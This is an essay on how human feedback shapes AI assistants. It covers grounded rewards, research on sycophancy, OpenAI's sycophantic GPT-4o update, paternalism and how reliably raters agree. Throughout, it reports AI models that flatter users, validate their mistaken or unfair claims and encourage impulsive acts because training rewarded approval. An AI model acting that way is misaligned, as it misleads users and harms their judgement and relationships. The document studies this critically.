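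Even when there is an outcome, the assistant's answer is rarely its only cause. Whether a talk goes well also depends on the speaker, the audience and the subject. Suppose one reply gives presenters a 65% chance of a good talk and another gives them 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a developer would have to follow up with about 1,500 presenters for each reply. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many, although those who answered might not be typical. A tutor meant to learn from one student's exams would have too few results to detect such a small difference.

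Delay also makes consequences harder to use as a reward. AlphaProof could make a hundred million proofs because the checker gave quick feedback each time, but a student takes only a few exams a year, and a change in diet may take decades to affect someone's health. The slowness of real-world trials would limit how fast an assistant could learn to help, though Silver and Sutton see it as a possible safety benefit because it would also limit how fast AI could improve itself.

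They suggest that an agent could learn to predict the consequences of its actions, such as how a recommendation will affect a user's sleep, and use those predictions to plan. This would save time, but a prediction made before anyone has tried the advice is also a prejudgement. Its advantage is that later measurements, if there are any, can correct it.

Prejudgement can also prevent harm. A doctor who spots a dangerous dose in an assistant's advice can reject the advice before a patient takes the drug, while a reward based on the patient's recovery comes too late to protect that patient. Silver and Sutton recognise that new drugs will still need trials, and people normally review a treatment before testing it on patients. Even if measured outcomes showed more reliably which treatments work, developers would still want someone to decide which ones an assistant may try.

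Someone also has to decide what to measure. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes exam results, error rates, profit, sales, visits and "likes". Profit may show that an assistant helped the company that runs it rather than its users, and a user who visits every day may be getting a lot of help or may just have formed a habit. A like fits their definition of a grounded reward because it is a real event that follows the agent's action. But it is also a person's approval, often given within seconds of reading, much like a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. If people tend to like answers that flatter them, an assistant rewarded with likes will learn to flatter, even though the signal is grounded.

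## Whether people approve of what helps them

People don't always approve of what helps them. This weakens an obvious defence of human judgement, which is that people's approval must be the right thing to train assistants on because assistants exist to help people. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may prefer a reply that takes their side to one that explains what they did wrong, even if the second reply would save the friendship. Even if they read both replies carefully and report their preference sincerely, a developer who trains on it will still get an assistant that takes the user's side.

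Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI agrees with, flatters or validates a user where accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. They have measured how much people's choices reward sycophancy and how it affects the users who receive it.

### How much raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train its early assistants to be helpful. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They fitted a formula similar to Bradley and Terry's, in which each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of winning. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

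Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. The effect was modest, as no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at cases where agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. They compared a response that corrected the user and explained why with a sycophantic response that agreed as convincingly as possible, chosen from 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher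 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the sycophantic response higher 95% of the time.

The crowd workers in this test did not hold the misconceptions and were not allowed to look anything up. When they chose the wrong answer, they probably did so because it had fooled them, not because they enjoyed being agreed with. A user who believes the misconception has both reasons to choose the wrong answer.

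Sharma and colleagues could not attribute sycophancy entirely to human feedback. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

A newer study by researchers at Meta gives less support to the simple explanation that people generally prefer agreement and models learn it from them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) treat agreement with a user as sycophantic only if the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They used an AI grader to record whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched people's labels on about 92% of test examples. For three public datasets, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed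 less.

| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors asking their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters slightly preferred replies that agreed with the user, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. The big exception was Chatbot Arena, where visitors who made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim were much more likely to prefer the reply that agreed with it.

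Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena visitor may pick the response they personally like, while a Community Alignment rater may be thinking more about values. The datasets also contain different questions, so the gap may have other causes. Still, the gap complicates the case for relying on users instead of hired raters, because users have a stake in being told they were right.

A small bias in the data can be harmful because training can magnify it. But some sycophancy doesn't come from raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a profile of the user before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often, without any further training.

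### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy changes how people handle their conflicts. If it only made people feel better, a developer might reasonably leave it alone.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A chart in the paper gives the human rate on ordinary requests for advice as 39% and labels the models' results as differences from it, which suggests that the gap is in percentage points. In that case, the models endorsed nearly nine in ten of the actions. If the 49% is instead a relative increase, they endorsed just under six in ten.

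Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was at fault. The vote had gone against the writer in every selected post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work.

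Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. Each person read either a reply that supported them or one that sided with the voters, without knowing that there had been a vote. In the third, 800 participants each had an eight-turn conversation with a model about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the model to be either sycophantic or not.

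| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic model with those who got the other one. Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. For real conflicts, the two differences are about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these, 75% of those who had received the challenging advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering advice.

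Even so, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. A developer choosing between the two models by these ratings would have released the one that made people less willing to apologise.

Some obvious remedies didn't help. A neutral tone had the same effect on people's judgement as a warm one. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they can't have been knowingly choosing comfort over good advice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, had criticised research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive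 it, and this evidence suggests that people may well not perceive it at all.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn, and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

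In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter later published in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of rewards based on user preference, but questioned the study's design. According to passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not capture how people behave in real social situations, where they are often sycophantic too. Meng also warned that making a model less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use.

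Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human comparison group is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, sometimes all at once. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because many users expect AI to be neutral. They got similar results with crowd workers, but accepted that they didn't know how a user's friends would compare.

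Meng's objection to the human comparison matters for the claim that AI flatters people more than other people do, but much less for the experiments, which compared one AI model with another. If friends also tell people what they want to hear, their advice could be just as harmful.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already met this problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

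OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

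The problem also got through testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

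By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI was more cautious about the cause of the episode than the explanation often given, which centres on the thumbs-up button. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that several may have contributed in combination. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

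The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. The early warning came from people who spent a long time with the model and compared its behaviour with a description of how it was supposed to behave. OpenAI was also watching user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the update. The episode is therefore good evidence against using quick approval as a target, but not against asking people what they think.

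### Preferences as the wrong target

A developer could try to fix this by collecting better preferences, perhaps after the person has calmed down and heard the friend's side. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even good preferences are the wrong target.

On one view, people's preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Someone might prefer a frank reply because they care about a friendship, or a flattering one because they want to feel better tonight. A comparison records which motive prevailed on one occasion, but not whether the person would want it to prevail in general or whether the two motives can be traded off on a single scale.

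Preferences also change, and some changes are easy to deal with. If the person learns that their friend had just lost a job, they may want different advice. An assistant can allow for this by aiming at what the person would want if they were better informed or had thought about it for longer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as only a partial solution, because sometimes a person's values change without any new information. People take up an art form and learn to love it, or move to a new way of life. They also get used to bad conditions and stop wanting anything better. The later preferences in these cases are no better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them by asking which are better informed. An assistant trained to satisfy a person's current preferences could also shift them in undesirable ways. A tutor could satisfy a student by teaching them well, or by getting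 them to expect less. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that methods based on preferences tend to treat every change of preference as equally valid, because they usually leave out the details that would justify some changes and not others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant. It would not assume it knew exactly what someone wanted. When a choice was hard, it would help the person understand the options without claiming to know which was best. It would respect the person's values, which can take priority over their immediate requests, and let those values develop without manipulation. It might try to talk an angry person out of hurting someone.

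This departs less from current practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters in RLHF usually judge whether a response is truthful or harmless, or how well it follows instructions, rather than what they would enjoy as users. These judgements are evidence about whether a response meets a standard, and developers could train a good assistant on them. The critique therefore applies more strongly to thumbs-up ratings than to the judgements of careful raters with written guidelines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also do not object to a learned score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price.

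People would still have to agree on the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but argues against relying on negotiation because participants could have harmful values and end up endorsing them. It calls for a set of non-negotiable objectives instead, and acknowledges that these would rule out a vast array of the preferences people have.

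### The charge of paternalism

If a person's own preferences don't determine what is good for them, somebody else has to decide, and that is an uncomfortable role for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel with a friend may leave out that the friend has treated them badly for years. An assistant that presses them to apologise could then do more harm than one that flatters them. A developer that gets this wrong will repeat the mistake in every similar conversation. Its theory of what is good for people may also be one that suits its business.

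These are strong reasons for an assistant not to act against what people say they want, but weaker reasons to reward it for agreeing with them. An assistant that says "I think you owe your friend an apology" leaves the decision to the user. It overrides the user if it refuses to write the angry email they asked for, or quietly softens it. Comforting someone who asks for comfort isn't sycophantic unless it means misleading them about something that matters.

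OpenAI now makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, not just following instructions literally. The other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

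The Model Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model that optimises for "immediate approval" will fail people in the situations they didn't anticipate. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an email they may regret, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

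The Model Spec treats feedback about style differently from feedback about objectivity. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, since people's feedback and context are the best evidence of how they like to be answered. Users can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still give both sides.

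Respecting a person's wishes is harder to define when those wishes conflict. Mowshowitz discusses someone who tells the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check with them first, but place the order if they say they are overriding their earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Either rule respects something the user asked for, so calling one paternalistic doesn't settle which is better.

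The Model Spec describes a goal that OpenAI says its current models don't fully meet. Developers also still need to find out which standards people would accept. One option is to ask them directly, without reference to any particular answer. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the spec on some of the points where they didn't. Someone can sincerely want an assistant that tells them when they are wrong and still give it a thumbs-down when it does. Training on the standard they chose, instead of their reaction to that one answer, overrides them much less than training on a standard they never saw.

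### Waiting to ask whether people are satisfied

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Cheng and colleagues likewise want developers to look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. Measuring long-term satisfaction keeps the user as the judge, which avoids much of the problem of paternalism, but lets them judge after seeing what happened. Silver and Sutton would count a user's later report as a grounded reward.

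Suppose people rate a flattering reply 6 out of 7 on the day, but only 4 after three months, when the friendship has ended. They rate a frank reply 5 both times. If the later rating has weight w and the first has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores 6 − 2w and the frank one scores 5. Training then favours the frank reply only if the later rating has more than half the weight.

To get those later ratings, a company would have to contact the same people again and link their answers to one particular conversation, despite the many they have had since. It would also have to keep randomly chosen groups of users on different versions of the model for months, or it couldn't tell the model's effect from everything else in their lives. This is hard to fit into companies' release schedules. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so a result that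 took three months would usually arrive after the next update was out.

The answers would also be skewed if a company surveyed only its remaining users. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model, so people who had enjoyed the flattery would be overrepresented. Counting how often people return would be cheaper than asking them, but it would be a worse measure for the same reason. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good.

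The advice can also affect the later rating. The flattering reply may have convinced the person that they were right, in which case they will blame the friend for the end of the friendship and remember the assistant as understanding them. If they then rate the reply 5.5 instead of 4, it scores 6 − 0.5w, which is higher than the frank reply's 5 whatever weight w the later rating gets. Nobody has shown that people remember advice this way, but participants who called a sycophantic model objective after eight turns may well still think so three months later.

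Some effects might never appear in a satisfaction rating. Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026), and someone losing a skill may not notice, particularly if the assistant keeps making up for it. A more specific question would help with at least some of this. "Are you two speaking again?" is harder to answer wrongly than "How satisfied are you with the advice?", though asking it assumes that they should be. The friend could say more about whether the advice was fair, but won't be asked because they aren't a user.

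## How far raters agree with one another, with themselves and with experts

Two raters can read the same pair of responses and choose different ones, even when developers know what they want raters to look for. Researchers usually check for this by giving some of the work to several people and counting how often they agree, but they often don't report the result. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no agreement figures in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

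### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of judgements on which two raters match. It makes raters look better than they are, because two people who guess will also match some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters choose between responses A and B, and each picks A half the time. If they chose at random, they would agree on 50% of the pairs on average. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

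Kappa is harder to interpret when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters each mark a rare error in 5% of responses. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found this problem in news summaries that OpenAI's raters had scored from 1 to 7. Most raters gave so many 7s that they would often have matched by chance. Two raters gave exactly the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50, even when weighted to give partial credit for near misses. For coherence, kappa was 0.31.

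Raters can all agree on a judgement and all be mistaken, as the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out. They may share a bias, such as always choosing the longer response, or vague instructions may lead them to judge something slightly different from what the developer intended. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which this seems to have happened. Its raters preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and they rated the trained model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought those summaries were fairly poor.

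### Agreement in the early studies

People agreed a little over 70% of the time in the studies that established RLHF for language models. The first three rows below come from Stiennon and colleagues and the last two from Ouyang and colleagues. The kappa column converts each agreement rate to kappa, assuming two equally likely options and no ties.

| Task | People compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
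|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | Raters with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Raters with one another, in the training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| Answers to customers' prompts (2022) | Raters who supplied the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Raters who supplied none of it | 77.3% | 0.55 |

Most of this disagreement can't be due to careless contractors, since the researchers agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with the raters. Stiennon and colleagues also trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and fired the weakest. Screening seems to have made little difference to agreement in the later study, where the raters in the last row had not taken the test the others had to pass.

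Researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person, but only about 65% when both were varied samples from the same trained model. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons as a model improves will need more of these harder comparisons. When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can help people catch oversights, but they can also talk each other into a mistake, and discussing every comparison in a large dataset would be impractical.

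Some of the disagreement was noise that extra raters could remove. Using the majority choice of three raters instead of a single rater's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The extra raters wouldn't have helped if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people split evenly. The improvement is close to what independent mistakes would produce: if every rater and researcher picked the better summary 83% of the time and erred independently, any two would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. Mistakes that raters and researchers shared wouldn't show up in this calculation. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

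The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained matched the choices of their own raters 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those raters matched one another. In principle, a reward model could match raters more often than they match one another. If each rater picked the better response 83% of the time and erred independently, two raters would agree 72% of the time, but a model that always picked the better response would agree with each rater 83% of the time.

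### The errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what a single quality score leaves out. Crowd workers checked for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

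Raters agreed very well on errors that are easy to see. Their agreement on whether a response had refused a reasonable request was 0.94 on AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but more reliable when a category is rare. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64, the lowest of the ten error types but still good by the usual standards.

A refusal also lowered the overall score more than any other error. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did misrepresenting the material in the prompt, such as by changing a detail when summarising an article. A model could therefore raise its score more by never refusing than by getting its facts right. The study found no effect from harmful content or bad grammar, but both were too rare in the sample for it to measure one.

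To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response the model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the proper response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and more contradictions, even though neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect people form an overall impression first and then find faults that fit it.

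Confident wording made factual errors harder for raters to catch. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid this instruction from the raters, and checked some of the responses themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Wording of the responses | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
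| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, about a fifth in normal ones, and less than a tenth in assertive ones. From cautious to assertive responses, the researchers found more errors while the crowd workers found fewer, even though the workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked only 300 examples and accept that their own judgements weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious responses were also shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap this wide.

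These results also show why an agreement score of 0.64 gives little assurance that the ratings are correct. Raters can agree that a response is fine because nearly all of them missed the same error.

Assertive responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters were rewarding tone, because good answers may sound more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the comparison that its developer had trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. This suggests that preference training may encourage assertiveness, but it is only one case. When raters checked for errors before giving an overall score, the score followed the errors slightly more closely.

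### Experts on harder questions

An obvious remedy is to hire experts in the subject. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, including suicide, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

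The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses instead of from the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally called poor. Averaging their scores would raise it to between 0.22 and 0.56. They differed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on responses about ADHD, though the gap between these topics was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

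In interviews, the psychiatrists gave reasons for their scores that each made sense but conflicted with one another. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Another thought a safe response could still fail by being so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again. The third cared most about cultural context, and gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of all responses a 2 for boundaries. The first psychiatrist thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first gave a 4.

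The figures probably make the problem look worse for RLHF than it is. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every response a 2 lowers the correlation, but this strictness would cancel out in a choice between two responses. The correlation also falls when the responses are of similar quality, because there is less real variation to detect. The interviews are more worrying, because a psychiatrist concerned about coldness and one concerned mainly about harm could choose differently between a warm reply and a guarded one, and a longer practice session might not change that.

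Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they see in person. Jafari and colleagues note that in trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Someone who reads a single AI reply knows much less than those clinicians did. The reader doesn't know the user's history or what the user will do next, and the same reply may help one person and harm another.

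People can disagree just as much when the question sounds factual. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two human raters read the abstracts of later papers and judged whether those papers had answered 90 research questions in astronomy. They chose between four labels: answered, partly addressed, asked by others but still open, and not addressed. They agreed on only 41% to 44% of judgements, compared with about 30% expected by chance, and kappa was 0.17. One rater labelled 24 of the questions "not addressed", while the other gave that label to only nine.

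This isn't good evidence about how much astronomers disagree. One rater was Mao, who isn't an expert and had built one of the systems under test, though the labels were blinded. The other was a professional annotation team. Mao attributes the disagreement mostly to the labels, since "substantially answered" and "important progress" can describe the same paper. But the raters used written definitions, a set order for applying them and worked examples, which is more guidance than many raters of AI answers get. On the 31 questions where the professional team was most confident, it agreed with the study's AI judge no better than it did overall.

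### Whether raters have a preference to report

Comparing raters with one another assumes that each has a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often don't, especially on questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists call these answers non-attitudes.

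On other questions, people do care about the subject but work out their preference on the spot, based on what they happen to notice. They choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate. Some prefer one of two options when choosing between them but give the other a higher score when rating them separately. These preferences give the developer real information, but the same rater might answer differently another day.

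Raters can also disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. If someone asks for advice before a presentation, each rater could prefer a different reply and would make the same choice a week later. Testing whether raters agree with themselves therefore can't reveal this problem. A developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

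Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to test how consistent raters are with themselves. People rated AI responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers compared the ratings each person gave to pairs of very similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Ratings were inconsistent for 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, although some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in ways that should have changed the rating.

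The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people little reason to prefer anything, and another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases illustrate inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

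PluriHarms compared people's scores on three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. About 71% of the time, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% of the time they were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The paper's abstract reports the 13 points as the effect of removing these raters, but its results section reports them as the gap between the two halves. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only half as much.

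The more consistent raters weren't necessarily better. Someone who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent and also have the highest average, which could explain part of the gap in average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by these tests would improve a reward model.

PluriHarms also differs from standard RLHF in that its raters judged how harmful a request was instead of comparing two answers to it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also think a developer can reasonably train on a weak preference, such as that of a rater who would choose A in 75% of contexts. Their argument is strongest for political neutrality, emotional support and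 controversial advice, where developers also have few other ways to find out what a good answer is.

### What scale adds

Companies that need hundreds of thousands of judgements have to collect them quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of responses for errors, and the median rater earned more than £13 an hour. A typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes on both responses, including any time spent looking things up. That may be enough to notice a refusal, but checking each claim in a how-to guide could take much longer. Raters paid by the task also earn less per hour if they check claims carefully than if they trust a confident tone.

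Harder work also reduces the number of people who can judge it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast AI rating with large educational tests, which use big pools of highly trained markers, many of whom do the job for years, so one erratic marker has little effect. AI companies often hire through crowdsourcing sites or bring in subject experts for a short project, so a few unusual raters can shift the results. For instance, two of the 15 raters in OpenAI's summarization data were consistently harsh, and a third was harsh and reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

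Fatigue and distress may also change raters' judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise but haven't tested that people under sustained strain may start to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose 70% of rested raters would choose a careful reply over a soothing one, but only 45% of exhausted raters would. If four-fifths of the labels come from exhausted raters, the two replies will appear equally good, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and less from people who compare ordinary answers. The same workers may do both jobs, however.

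Raters can also save time by asking an AI which response is better, in which case the developer is paying for human judgement but getting a chatbot's. The usual quality checks could easily reward this, because AI models often agree with each other more than people do. In Mao's study, two leading models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.17 for the two human raters. Two raters who secretly relied on those models would have looked far more reliable than two careful people working alone, and a developer who gave bonuses for agreement would have paid them more.

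### Disagreement as difference

Some questions have more than one good answer, so raters who disagree on them may all be judging well, even though disagreement has mostly counted against raters so far.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. The answer 1957 refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A majority vote would pick one date and discard a historical perspective that still matters to many people.

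In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on subjects where religion, language or region might affect what people found acceptable. Three people judged three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. Picking a single winner for each prompt made the first response look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the others. But the response with the fewest wins was nearly as acceptable as the first, since a majority accepted the three responses on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively.

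Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval, so the observed 79% could reflect either several well-founded points of view or a tendency to accept most responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues found that some of them reflected coherent local, practical or cultural perspectives.

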